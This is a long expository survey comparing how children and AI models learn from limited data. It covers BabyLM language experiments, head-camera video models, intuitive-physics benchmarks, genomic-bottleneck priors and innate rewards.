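Children hear simple sentences before they can follow complicated ones. Curriculum learning imitates this by arranging the training text from easy to hard. It has been among the most popular ideas in the BabyLM challenge but one of the least effective. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* reports that it did not seem to improve most of the models of 2023 and 2024. The exception was a method from Suchir Salhan and colleagues, which helped in several languages. They left the order of the text unchanged and varied which words the model had to fill in, starting with nouns and verbs and adding other kinds of word later.

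Feng and colleagues likewise found that arranging conversations by the age of the child made little difference, although the order of sentences within a conversation did matter. In 2025, the better curricula chose each next text based on the model's progress, for example by selecting text for which its predictions were still uncertain. The benefit came from grouping similar examples together, not from moving from easy to hard. Some evidence did support starting simple, since models with fewer than 200 million parameters learned better from simplified text followed by the original.

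More passes over the training data helped models in 2024, but when Gülbahar and colleagues gave standard next-token models more than ten passes, the results got worse. A likely reason for the difference is that many of the 2024 models were trained to fill in hidden words. Each pass hides different words, so the same sentence becomes a new exercise, whereas a next-token model repeats the same one.

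Teams can also restate a passage instead of repeating it. Mixtures of natural and synthetic text did better in 2025 than either alone. Qiushi Engine used compact restatements for its first model, then tried to reduce reliance on words that often occur together. For example, if someone in a passage moves a key from a drawer to a box, a model may still fill in "drawer" later because "key" and "drawer" often occur together. The system hid more of the nearby clues so that the model had to use earlier parts of the passage. This raised the model's average score from 42.02 to 42.25.

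### Questions that models get wrong

BLiMP covers many ordinary rules, but Chomsky's argument concerns sentences that children rarely hear. To turn "The girl who can swim is laughing" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, would wrongly give "Can the girl who swim is laughing?" Both rules give the same result for a short sentence such as "The girl can swim", so most of what children hear doesn't show which is right.

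In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network on 9.6 million words from recordings of children's conversations and tested them on such questions. A transformer favoured the correct rule 26% of the time, and an older type of network 15%. In the 2026 PoSH-Bench study, models trained on up to 50 million words were hardly better than chance at forming questions, and more text did not help.

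More text does improve models' ordinary grammar, but each tenfold increase helps less than the last. One family of models scored 59% on BLiMP after training on a million words, 73% after 10 million and 80% after 100 million. Bazin and colleagues estimate that five-year-olds, whose grammar is much like an adult's, have heard about 50 million words, somewhat more than the 20 to 40 million the recordings suggest.

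Bazin and colleagues argue that models trained on a child's amount of language don't support some researchers' claim that language models refute Chomsky, because these models miss the rules on which his argument rests. They add that these failures don't prove that grammar is innate either. In 2024, Evelina Leivada and colleagues questioned testing models by comparing correct and incorrect versions of a sentence, because people can judge a sentence on its own. These objections are strongest against broad claims about how children learn grammar. They don't overturn the narrower finding that a network without innate grammar can learn many common rules from 10 to 100 million words.

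### A network that lives through a child's days

BabyLM models start from written words, but infants have to find the words first. Raviv and colleagues trained a separate network, which they call a learning agent, on the speech recorded around each of eight children in the First 1,000 Days project. According to the Russian magazine N + 1, *Science* published the work in late 2026. The agent has three parts:

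- An encoder divides sound into slices of 20 milliseconds and sorts them into 512 kinds of sound unit. It learns by hiding most of the sound and predicting which units belong in the gaps.
- A decoder learns to predict the next unit from the ones before it.
- A dictionary stores the words whose units the decoder has come to predict reliably.

All parts of the agent start with no knowledge of speech. The agent goes through the recordings in their original order, one simulated day at a time, beginning at the age of two months. Each day contains two hours of speech at first and eight hours from 14 months on. At the end of each day, the agent replays speech from that day and earlier ones, with recent days more likely to be replayed. This roughly imitates what the brain is thought to do during sleep.

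Every week, the researchers test the agent on speech from the following week. A word counts as correctly predicted if the decoder stays confident through at least 90% of the word's length, and it counts as learned after 15 correct predictions. The researchers take the start of each word from the transcript, so a high score does not mean that the agent found the word boundaries on its own.

The eight agents learned an average of 37.5 of the 39 English speech sounds, most of them by 12 to 15 months. Those with enough recordings later learned thousands of words. Raviv and colleagues then compared the agents with the children on 649 common words, using parents' monthly reports of what each child understood. The children knew half of the words at ages from about 12 to 22 months. On average, the agents reached the same vocabulary sizes within 22 days of the children.

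Part of this agreement was built in, because the researchers used each child's own vocabulary to set the amount of replay, the number of adjustments per hour of speech and the timing of the decoder's learning for that child. Parents also stopped reporting comprehension at 16 months, so after that age the agents are compared with a curve fitted to the earlier reports. The agents also learned nouns in a similar order to the children. This is better evidence because the researchers did not choose any of the settings to produce it, though any learner would tend to learn common words first.

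The agent learned hardly any words unless it replayed speech it had already heard. Each day it needed to process 25 to 30 times as much speech as it newly received, and processing more than that helped little. One agent received about 10 million new words a year. With replay, at 25 times that amount, it processed 250 million words a year, more than Patel estimates a person hears or reads in 18 years.

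The agent also learned much less when the researchers removed some of the speech from its input. With 30% of the speech, or about 8,000 words a day, it learned 80 of the 649 words by 24 months. With half, or about 14,000 words a day, it learned only 19% as many words overall as with all the speech, even though the average child in the Denver recordings heard fewer than 14,000 words a day. Raviv and colleagues take this as evidence that modelling a child requires dense recordings. It also suggests that the agent needs more speech than a child does, although it might have learned more with settings chosen for less speech.

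The speech given to the agent was also much easier to understand than what the children heard. The original recordings were noisy, so the researchers had a program read the transcripts aloud in eight clear female voices, one modelled on the child's mother. They kept a passage only if speech-recognition software could transcribe it almost perfectly. This process removed overlapping talk, background noise and natural intonation. The transcripts contained many errors, so the clean speech only partly matched what people had said.

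Even so, simulating 30 months of childhood took about 42 hours on a single processor. For this limited kind of learning, a machine can process a child's experience hundreds of times faster than the child does.

### Sound, grammar, meaning and world knowledge

A network can learn the sounds of English from the amount of speech a child hears, without any built-in list of them. All eight agents did so, each trained on speech from a different child's home. No agent has yet done it from these children's original recordings, with the noise and overlapping voices left in, which is the harder part of an infant's task.

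A network can learn much of ordinary English agreement and word order from a child's amount of text. Some rules seem to need a minimum amount of text. When Charpentier and colleagues tested models on the past tense of invented verbs, scores did not change over the first 10 to 50 million words of training, then began to rise. But no one has yet shown that a network can learn to form complex questions from a child's input without innate grammar or some other help.

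Learning a word's form is much easier than learning its meaning. The agent could predict the sounds of "cup" but had no way to connect them with a cup, whereas a child whose parents tick "cup" on the checklist can pick one out. Text-only models can at least learn how words relate to each other. One BabyLM test measures whether a model attributes properties to the right things and extends them to new cases, such as from birds to a new kind of bird. Recursive transformers scored 53% after training on 10 million words and 60% after 100 million, where guessing gives 50%. Models trained on 100 million words also fall well short of children at recognising when someone breaks the conventions of conversation, for example by saying too little. Connecting words with things requires another source of information, such as video from a child's head camera.

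The small models do worst on world knowledge. On a test of everyday physical actions, the leading entries of 2026 scored between 36% and 41%, when guessing would score 37.5%. Results are erratic on a test of keeping track of objects as people move them between boxes, where GPT-BERT did worse with 100 million words of training text than with 10 million. Large models have learned much of this knowledge from text, but they had trillions of words, which can include facts people rarely mention. A child hears far too few words for that, and presumably relies mostly on watching and dropping things to learn that cups fall.

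## Vision models trained on what children see

Egocentric video, recorded by a camera on a child's head, shows roughly what the child sees while people are talking. Networks trained on a few hundred hours of it have learned to track things that move and find the edges of objects. They have learned few words, and the networks tested on hidden objects did no better than chance.

### Two collections of head-camera video

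Jessica Sullivan and colleagues published the SAYCam collection in 2021. According to Su and colleagues, it contains 472 hours of video from three children, S, A and Y, who each wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. S contributed the most, 194 hours. A child is awake for roughly 9,000 hours in that period, so S's videos cover about 2% of that time.

BabyView, a newer collection from Stanford University, covers more children at a higher resolution, and its cameras also record head movement. Published counts of its 2025 release range from 31 children and 863 hours to 34 children and 868 hours. Most of the children were between six and 30 months old, and a few were as old as five. The recordings average less than 30 hours per child, so they capture only a small part of each childhood.

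A head camera shows where a child's head is pointing but not where the eyes are looking, and it does not record touch or taste. The SAYCam recordings last only one to two hours each, so the data used to train a network on them may include a child using a word but none of the occasions on which the child learned it.

### Matching words to pictures

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of S's video. They paired about 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. One part of the network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another part did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists similar if the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and different if they did not. For a frame *v* and its utterance *c*, the penalty is

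−log [e^(*s*(*v*, *c*)/*τ*) / Σⱼ e^(*s*(*v*, *c*ⱼ)/*τ*)],

where *s* measures similarity, *τ* is a constant and the sum covers all the utterances in the current batch. This resembles the penalty in language pretraining, except that the network has to pick out the right utterance instead of the next token.

The researchers then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's own video. It chose the right frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With pictures of objects from outside the child's home, it scored 34.7%. The network had no built-in knowledge of words or objects, so a child could in principle learn some word meanings just from what tends to be in view when people say a word. In 2025, Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with all three SAYCam children and several kinds of network. The networks learned some words from each child's video, though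 results varied from child to child.

A harder test gave a much poorer result. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network on BabyView, which has 14 times as much video as Vong's 61 hours, and tested them on about 3,700 two-way choices, using words from each network's own training data. Networks trained on BabyView did hardly better than guessing. The table shows how the kind that learns by matching, as Vong's did, performed after training on different material in similar amounts.

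| Training material | Match between words and pictures, from 0 to 1 | Nouns and adjectives | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras (BabyView) | 0.01 | 53% | 54% |
| Cameras worn by adults | 0.02 | 50% | 52% |
| Instructional videos | 0.19 | 61% | 52% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.92 | 69% | 64% |
| Guessing | – | 50% | 50% |

Lin and colleagues measured the match by using a separate model to score how well each utterance fitted the picture from the same moment and how well it fitted a random picture. The table gives the difference between the two distributions of scores. For BabyView it is close to zero, which makes sense, since a parent who says "Grandma's coming tomorrow" is not describing anything in view.

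The network's average score fell steadily as the researchers randomly reassigned more of the captions in the photograph collection, but it was still 61% when they had shuffled three-quarters of them. A network can therefore learn from data with many wrong pairings if the remaining ones are clear. Head-camera video seems to contain too few clear pairings, and its blur and clutter may add to the difficulty.

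The results from Vong and Lin are compatible because their tests differed. Vong's main test used 22 familiar concepts and pictures from the same child's home, while Lin's included rarer words and unfamiliar pictures, some of them cartoons. Vong's network had learned something about words, but mostly about common ones in familiar surroundings.

In Lin's experiments, training on sight and language together improved neither. After training with BabyView's pictures, one text network's score on language tests fell from 72.4% to 71.4%, and another's from 58.8% to 54.6%. Lin and colleagues suspect that networks need to use pointing and gaze, and to link speech to things seen earlier or later. Children may also benefit from learning more at some moments than others. In Smith and Yu's experiments, toddlers learned a toy's name best when the toy dominated their view, whereas these networks give every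 pairing of words and picture equal weight.

### Early estimates of how much video is enough

Before researchers had much head-camera video, they tried to estimate how much a network would need to recognise objects as well as people do. In 2021, Emin Orhan trained networks on increasing amounts of natural video and measured how well they recognised objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He then fitted a scaling law, a formula that gives a model's error as a function of its size and the amount of its training data. He extended the trend to human-level accuracy and estimated that reaching it would take about a million years of video.

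In 2023 he revised his estimate, this time increasing the size of the network and the resolution of the images along with the amount of video. From the new trend, he estimated that a network with 2.5 billion parameters could reach roughly human accuracy after 20,000 hours of video, about as long as a child has been awake by the age of five. That is about 400,000 times less video than he had estimated two years earlier.

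The estimate could change so much because extrapolation magnifies small errors. Suppose that accuracy rises by *k* percentage points each time the amount of video grows tenfold, and that the network is 40 points short. It then needs

10^(40/*k*)

times as much video. If *k* is 5, that is 100 million times as much. If *k* is 20, it is only 100 times as much. Better training methods can raise *k*, so the first estimate described the methods of 2021 and not a permanent limit. The second is also an extrapolation, since the largest network in the 2023 study had 633 million parameters and the longest training set was 5,000 hours.

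In another study, Orhan and Lake trained networks on much less data, about 200 hours of video from one SAYCam child. The best network did about 70% as well, on average, as a strong network trained on ImageNet. But to test such a network on a task, researchers usually have to train an extra part of it with labelled examples, which infants do not get.

### Predicting the second frame

The Zero-shot World Model does not need labels. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including under actions not yet taken. "Zero-shot" means the network performs a task without any training examples for it. Aw, Kotar and colleagues introduced the model in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (April 2026) and trained one version entirely on BabyView.

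In training, the network receives two frames of video that are between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. It sees all of the first frame, *f*₁. The researchers cut the second frame, *f*₂, into 1,024 small square patches and show the network a random 10% of them. The network, Ψ, has to reconstruct the whole second frame, and training minimises the average of

‖Ψ(*f*₁, visible patches of *f*₂) − *f*₂‖²,

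the squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels.

Suppose the first frame shows a hand next to a red cup. It shows how the cup looks, but not where the cup will be a moment later. A few patches of the second frame can be enough to show the new position. If one of them contains part of the cup's rim slightly further to the left, the network can infer that the cup has moved left and copy the rest of its appearance from the first frame. The network therefore learns to take appearance from the first frame and motion from the patches of the second.

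Showing the network 10% of a frame's patches removed about 90% of the error in predicting the rest. When the researchers hid 45% of each frame instead of 90% of one, the same total amount was visible, but the network did much worse on the tests. It could no longer rely on a few patches to show how things had moved.

### Finding an object with an imagined push

After training, the researchers can find an object in a still picture by making the network predict what would happen if part of it moved. To find a cup on a table, for example, they give the network the picture and a second frame that is almost entirely hidden, in which they place a small patch of the cup slightly to one side. The network predicts that the whole cup has moved, because the parts of a cup moved together in its training videos, and that the table has stayed where it was. They compare this prediction with one made without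 moving the patch, and the pixels that moved show where the cup ends and the table begins.

Other tasks use the same three steps of changing the input slightly, comparing the two predictions and summarising the difference. To follow a point, the researchers change the first frame at that point and find where the change appears in the predicted second frame. To judge depth, they give the network two views of a scene from slightly different positions, like those of a person's two eyes. Nearby things shift more between the views than distant ones.

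Trained on the 868 hours of BabyView, the network followed points in real videos about as well as the best specialised systems, which had learned from labelled examples. It did slightly worse on computer-generated videos. It was more than 90% accurate at judging which of two points was further away. It matched several systems trained on human labels at finding objects, but not SAM 2, which Meta trained on far more labels.

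A version trained on only 132 hours of one child's video, recorded when the child was nine to 30 months old, did about as well as the full version on most tasks. The video amounts to about 13 days of waking time, at ten hours a day. Another version did similarly well after going through the same video only once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled only within each day or a shorter period. Learning this way is harder because networks tend to forget earlier material unless their data are fully shuffled.

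A network trained on about 7,000 hours of more varied video, drawn from the internet and research collections, performed only a little better than the one trained on BabyView. For these abilities, the training method therefore matters more than the variety of the video.

The abilities improved at different rates. Aw and colleagues equate the full training run with about 95 days of waking experience. By that measure, 80% of the eventual improvement took about four days for judging depth, eight for basic physics, 17 for following points and 66 for finding objects. These figures can't yet be used to predict how infants develop, because some of the tests are easier than others and nobody has given the same tests to children.

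The researchers didn't tell the network what an object is, but they chose the rule that things which move together belong to one object. Spelke's object system contains a similar principle. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have provided such procedures as fixed circuits in the brain, while infants learn everything else from experience. When the researchers used a simpler method to get answers from the same network, its performance fell to about the level of earlier self-supervised models. The experiment therefore shows how much a learner can get from a small amount of video if it starts with the right procedures, but not that infants start without knowledge of objects.

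### What the physics test leaves out

Aw and colleagues tested the model's understanding of physics with short clips of a hand and one or two objects. The clips covered five situations:

- an object moving as a whole;
- the top one of two stacked objects moving;
- the bottom one moving;
- one object pushing another;
- an object staying put when something moves away from it.

The network received the first frame and the hand's next position, and predicted the rest. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the first frame was. The network's predictions were correct nearly every time in almost all categories.

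This is a lenient standard, and the test covers only a fraction of a second. It doesn't test object permanence, because a network given only two frames has no memory of an object that disappeared several seconds earlier. It also doesn't test whether the network accounts for mass, since a hand can push a light or a heavy object to the same place. The model tends to produce a blurred average when several outcomes are possible, which would make longer predictions difficult.

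### Measuring surprise in a video model

IntPhys 2, a test that Florian Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2025, includes hidden objects and adapts the looking-time test for infants to machines. Each question pairs a possible video with an impossible one, such as a video in which an object fails to reappear. The model should score the impossible one as more surprising.

In December 2025, Su and colleagues reported results for V-JEPA, a kind of model from Meta. V-JEPA learns by hiding parts of a video and predicting them. It predicts a summary of each hidden part, in the form of a list of numbers, instead of the pixels themselves. The researchers calculate its surprise from the difference between the predicted summary *p* and the summary *a* of what actually appears, and average this over the *T* frames of the video:

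surprise = (1/*T*) Σ ‖*p*ₜ − *a*ₜ‖.

The model gets a pair right if its average surprise is lower for the possible video.

| Model | Training video | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam | 472 | 50% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | SAYCam | 472 | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Instructional videos | 128 | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly internet video | 1.73 million | 52% |
| People | – | – | 96% |

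The largest model was trained on about 3,700 times as much video as SAYCam provides, but it did no better than the others. The amount of video therefore can't have been the only problem.

The scoring method may understate what the models have learned. It averages surprise over the whole video, whereas infants can react to the one moment when something goes wrong. If an impossible event raises surprise by 20% in only five frames out of 100, the average rises by just 1%, and a small difference in lighting or camera movement could easily cancel that out. Su and colleagues found that the surprise curves for the two videos in a pair were nearly the same, so the average is very sensitive to noise.

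Scores also depend on how difficult the videos are. Earlier in 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues reported that V-JEPA scored 98% on the first version of IntPhys, which has simpler scenes. IntPhys 2 adds moving cameras, changing shadows and more natural obstacles. A model that can tell possible from impossible events only in the simpler scenes has probably not learned a general principle about objects.

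Aw's success and Su's failure are compatible because the tests measure different things. V-JEPA 2 also did nearly perfectly on Aw's short clips, but it was close to guessing on IntPhys 2. Predicting where a visible cup will be in a third of a second is much easier than remembering a cup behind a screen. However, V-JEPA 2 was trained on internet video. When Aw and colleagues trained it on BabyView instead, it did worse on the short clips, so their own model makes better use of a child's video.

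Su and colleagues point out that SAYCam contains far less video than a child sees, so training on more of this kind of video might still help. But if infants are born with object permanence, as Wood's chicks seem to be, a network trained only on video starts at a disadvantage.

### Whether acting helps

Su and colleagues also suggest that children learn physics by connecting what they see with their own movements. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this idea. They started with a vision-language model (a network that takes both pictures and text as input) that already had internet-scale training, and gave it 10,000 pictures of towers of two to four blocks.

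One group of models learned by trial and error. For each picture, the model proposed 16 answers, such as how far to move a block, and received more reward for answers that came closer to making the tower stable. The other group saw the correct answers and learned to reproduce them. If acting teaches physics, the first group should have done better on new tasks.

Models that learned by trial and error and models that learned by studying answers both almost mastered the tasks they had trained on. In both groups, those trained to straighten the top block scored an average of 20 points out of 20. But when these models had to move a block on the floor into line, both groups scored slightly below zero, though the new task differed mainly in how far the block had to move. On photographs of real wooden towers, models trained to judge stability were right 60% of the time after trial and error and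 59% after studying answers. People did better than both.

The one advantage of trial and error was that models trained this way on two tasks in turn remembered the first, while models that learned from answers forgot much of it.

The experiment is only weak evidence about children. In the main version, the model acted once per picture and never saw the tower fall. Showing it the results of two earlier moves did not help, but the model had not chosen those moves. A toddler, by contrast, chooses what to build, watches it collapse and tries again. The researchers also adjusted only a small part of each network. Their results do show that rewarding a model for good actions is not enough to teach it general physics.

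### Internet-trained models on children's tests

In January 2026, leading models still did badly on BabyVision, the benchmark of visual tasks that children can solve. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7% of the questions right, while adults got 94.1%. In a small pilot study, the model was about 20% behind six-year-olds. GPT-5.2 got 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*.

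The models often failed to follow a line past the point where it crossed another, and they did poorly on tasks that require imagining shapes in three dimensions. No model scored above 20.5% on counting stacked blocks, while people scored 100%. Chen and colleagues think putting a picture into words loses information such as the exact path of a line. People usually solve such puzzles by tracing the line with a finger or marking the picture.

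Scores rose quickly during the year. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published BabyVision scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for its own Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026). These models could write and run Python, for example to enlarge part of a picture, so part of the improvement may come from the tools. Stronger models have followed, including Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026).

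Other tests suggest that models acquire abilities in a different order from children. In 2025, Yijiang Li and colleagues tested more than 200 models on questions based on core knowledge and later stages of child development. The models did worse on abilities that appear early in childhood, such as object permanence, than on later ones. Larger models were much better at the later abilities but little or no better at the early ones.

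A test of conservation shows how a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 192 videos in which an amount stayed the same while its appearance changed, such as water poured into a different glass. Each was paired with a similar video in which the amount did change. On both kinds of video combined, 112 models scored between about 20% and 69%, where guessing would get 33%. Six adults got 98.35% on a sample of the questions.

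Models that did well when the amount stayed the same tended to do badly when it changed. Most of them favoured the answer "the same". Random guessing would get both videos of a pair right about 11% of the time, but 82 of the 112 models did so less than 10% of the time. The three best were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, so newer models may do better.

When the researchers replaced the videos with blank images, models answered "the same" 85.7% of the time on questions where that was correct, compared with about 60% with the real videos. The models had apparently learned from text that pouring water does not change its amount, and the videos made them less accurate on these questions. Showing more frames did not reliably help. Five-year-olds make the opposite mistake because they trust what they see.

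## Explanations of the difference in data use

Five-year-olds have learned to hold a conversation from about 20 to 40 million words. A language model trained on that much text learns a good deal of grammar but very little about the world. Frank lists three possible reasons for the difference: what evolution has built into the brain, what children take in through their other senses, and how they interact with people. Other researchers point to the brain's size or its ability to replay and imagine events.

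### How much there is to explain

A large model is trained on about 120,000 to 200,000 times as many words as a person hears or reads by adulthood. This ratio overstates the difference that needs explaining. Developers use so much text because more of it keeps improving their models, which have to answer questions about law, chemistry and programming in dozens of languages.

Children and models can both learn a task from a short explanation, which allows a narrower comparison. The parts of a model that learn from prompts form after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A five-year-old, who has heard the equivalent of 27 to 53 million tokens, can learn a simple game from an explanation, so the model needs about 50 to 200 times as much language. This is a low estimate, because a model is still poor at learning from prompts when those parts first form.

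The effects of independent causes multiply, so two causes that each reduce the data needed tenfold would together explain a 100-fold difference, and five would explain a 100,000-fold difference. Causes that overlap would explain less.

### What fits in a genome

Evolution could give a child a prior that speeds up learning, but it has to pass that prior on through the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters. There are four kinds of letter, so each carries two bits, for a total of about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel gives three gigabytes in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which would be right if each letter took up a byte.

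The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares this capacity with the brain's wiring. He assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need

10¹¹ × 1,000 × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A trained artificial network wouldn't fit either. With a trillion parameters of one byte each, it takes up 1,000 gigabytes.

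However, the genome can hold rules for building a brain. A short rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size. A brain's design has to fit into a small genome, a constraint Zador calls the genomic bottleneck, and he thinks this favours general rules that work in many situations. Inherited rules can also produce quite specific behaviour. For example, deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow typical of their own.

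Despite its limited capacity, the genome could hold a powerful prior. Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of everything a speaker knows about a language, 12.5 million bits, is only 0.2% of that capacity. Children learn whichever language they hear, so they don't inherit a vocabulary, but a few million inherited bits about how objects, people and languages usually work could rule out an enormous number of wrong hypotheses. Nobody knows how much of the genome encodes such a prior, and much of it serves other parts of the body or has no known function.

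### Starting from a compressed network

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested Zador's idea on artificial networks. They represented the genome with a small network that took the labels of two neurons in a larger network and produced the strength of the connection between them. In each round, they trained the large network briefly on a task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. They used the small network's output as the large network's starting point in the next round, and repeated this hundreds of times.

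For recognising handwritten digits, the small network generated a large network with 322 times as many parameters. Before any training of its own, the large network got 94% of digits right, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. On photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and aeroplanes, a network generated from 92 times fewer parameters got 76% right before training, where guessing would get 10%.

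The generated networks started at 76% and then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached 76% by training. They helped with some new tasks but not others. Starting from the digit network slightly slowed learning to recognise pictures of clothing, while starting from the photograph network cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. An uncompressed copy of the trained network did equally well, so the saving came from the earlier training, and the bottleneck preserved it.

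An inherited prior might therefore reduce the data a child needs by a factor of about 20 on problems like those their ancestors faced, such as recognising objects. The reduction should be smaller for board games and chemistry. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks generated in a similar way also handled increases in task complexity better, but this does not show that they needed less data.

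A useful prior for language can come from data other than language. The LessWrong essay in reply to Byrnes describes a 2026 experiment in which Lee and colleagues first trained a model on 160 million tokens from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The model then learned from web text, code or mathematics 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Initial training on ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text helped less. A short program can generate these grids, so such a prior would easily fit in a genome, but the speedup is modest.

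Patel objects to any explanation based on priors. A model that has finished pretraining has a very rich prior, yet developers still pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each new professional skill. In training by trial and error, the model may attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice. But the same model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. The objection therefore applies mainly to lasting changes in a model's parameters, for which a good prior doesn't seem to be enough.

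### A game without familiar cues

Adults bring a lot of knowledge to any new task. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much some of this knowledge helps. The researchers designed a game in which a figure has to fetch a key and reach a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and enemies. They then redrew the game to hide various cues without changing how it worked, and had 120 people play each version without instructions.

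| What the game hid | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object is | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| What the figure can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Which surfaces and ladders are alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Which things are objects at all | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these | 20 | 40 |

With everything hidden, players took 11 times as long and moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to more than double the pay. The real slowdown may be larger, since the game stopped after 30 minutes and the people who quit were probably weaker players than those who stayed.

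The redrawn games were also more cluttered, and the clutter itself could have slowed people down. To check this, Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller game to a program that learned by trial and error and had no knowledge of ladders or keys. Hiding most of the cues made no significant difference to the program. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network was designed on the assumption that things that look alike also behave alike.

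These cues leave much of the difference unexplained. People finished a simple game with about 3,000 key presses, while the program needed about four million, or 1,300 times as many. When the researchers gave the game unfamiliar textures, people needed 6,500 key presses, and the program still needed about 600 times as many. The players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a figure left. The researchers also built a version that reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and they found it extremely hard themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times.

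In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built a program that starts with concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. It learned simple video games nearly as quickly as people do. This is good evidence that the right prior can remove most of the human advantage in such games.

A prior can also hurt performance. In another of Dubey's games, players saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

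The experiment explains why an adult learns a game or a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. It explains less about how children learn a first language, because people had to acquire their prior knowledge, such as knowledge of keys and ladders, at some point. Dubey and colleagues note, however, that the cues that mattered most correspond to the knowledge infants acquire earliest. Even two-month-olds seem to see objects as separate from their background, which was among the most useful things to know in the game.

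### Innate rewards

Evolution could also determine what a child finds interesting or unpleasant, and the child could learn the rest. Adam Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind, described this idea to Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Developers usually train a network to reduce one simple penalty, such as the error in predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects that the brain has many penalties and rewards, for different regions and stages of development, which together form a curriculum.

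His account draws on Byrnes's theory of the brain. An older part, which includes the brainstem, has its own crude senses and innate reactions. It might make a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. The learning part, mainly the cortex, comes to predict the flinch from whatever happened just before. Because people also use the cortex to understand words and situations, they can later feel the same alarm on hearing that a spider is on their back. Evolution only has to specify the crude detector, and learning extends the reaction to cases that no ancestor met.

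This would suit a small genome. Patel remarks that a reward can take one line of computer code, so a thousand of them would take up very little space. Surveys of the mouse brain also provide some biological evidence. They have found many more unusual cell types in the older regions than in the cortex, as one would expect if genes wired the older regions in detail. But this finding doesn't show that the older regions reduce the amount of data an animal needs.

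The best evidence from AI concerns curiosity. Programs used to fail at video games that give almost no points until the player has explored for a long time. DeepMind's Agent57, which rewards itself for reaching new situations, was the first program to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a common test. But it needed nearly 80 billion frames of play, about 42 years' worth at 60 frames a second, so the right reward can make a task learnable without making the learning efficient.

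Marblestone calls his view a hunch, and nobody has estimated how much data innate rewards save. The essay in reply to Byrnes describes him as sceptical that these rewards are a large factor.

### The other senses

A child who hears the word "zebra" at the zoo already knows about animals, legs and stripes, and only has to learn the name. A model trained on text has to learn all of this from how people use words. Seeing and touching things could therefore make each word much more informative.

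If counting sensory input brings a person's total to 100 billion tokens, which is within Patel's estimate, DeepSeek's training set is only 330 times as large. But this calculation treats a minute of looking at a wall as equivalent to pages of text, and it doesn't show that sensory input makes language easier to learn.

The main objection is that people blind or deaf from an early age still reach normal general intelligence. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading may take in much less language than hearing people.

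The development of blind children is a strong argument against explaining the difference by the quantity of visual data, but a weaker one against explaining it by sensory experience in general. Blind children still handle objects, move around and feel the physical effects of their actions. No child has learned from language alone, as text-only models do.

Experiments have not yet found that input from the other senses helps networks much with language, and Lin and colleagues' text networks did slightly worse when they were also trained on pictures. The other senses probably matter a great deal for knowing that cups fall, but there is little evidence that they explain a large part of the difference in data use for grammar or vocabulary.

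### Choosing what to learn

Rowland, Westermann and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing language*, propose a framework in which children build language from what they hear, using abilities that change as they grow. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' summary, *Brains over Bots* (2025), children seek out experience by crawling to a toy, putting it in their mouths or pointing at it, and each new skill changes what they can learn next. On this view, children's advantage comes from how they learn, not how much information they receive. The framework is a guide for future theories and doesn't measure how much data these activities save.

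In principle, learners who choose their own data can need much less of it. Suppose a child wants to know how far a cup can stick out over the edge of a table before it falls. Someone who only watches cups in random positions needs to see a hundred or more to find the tipping point to within 1% of the possible range. A child who moves the cup can halve the remaining range with each try and needs only seven tries. The advantage grows as the answer has to be more exact, but most of what children learn can't be found by repeatedly halving a range.

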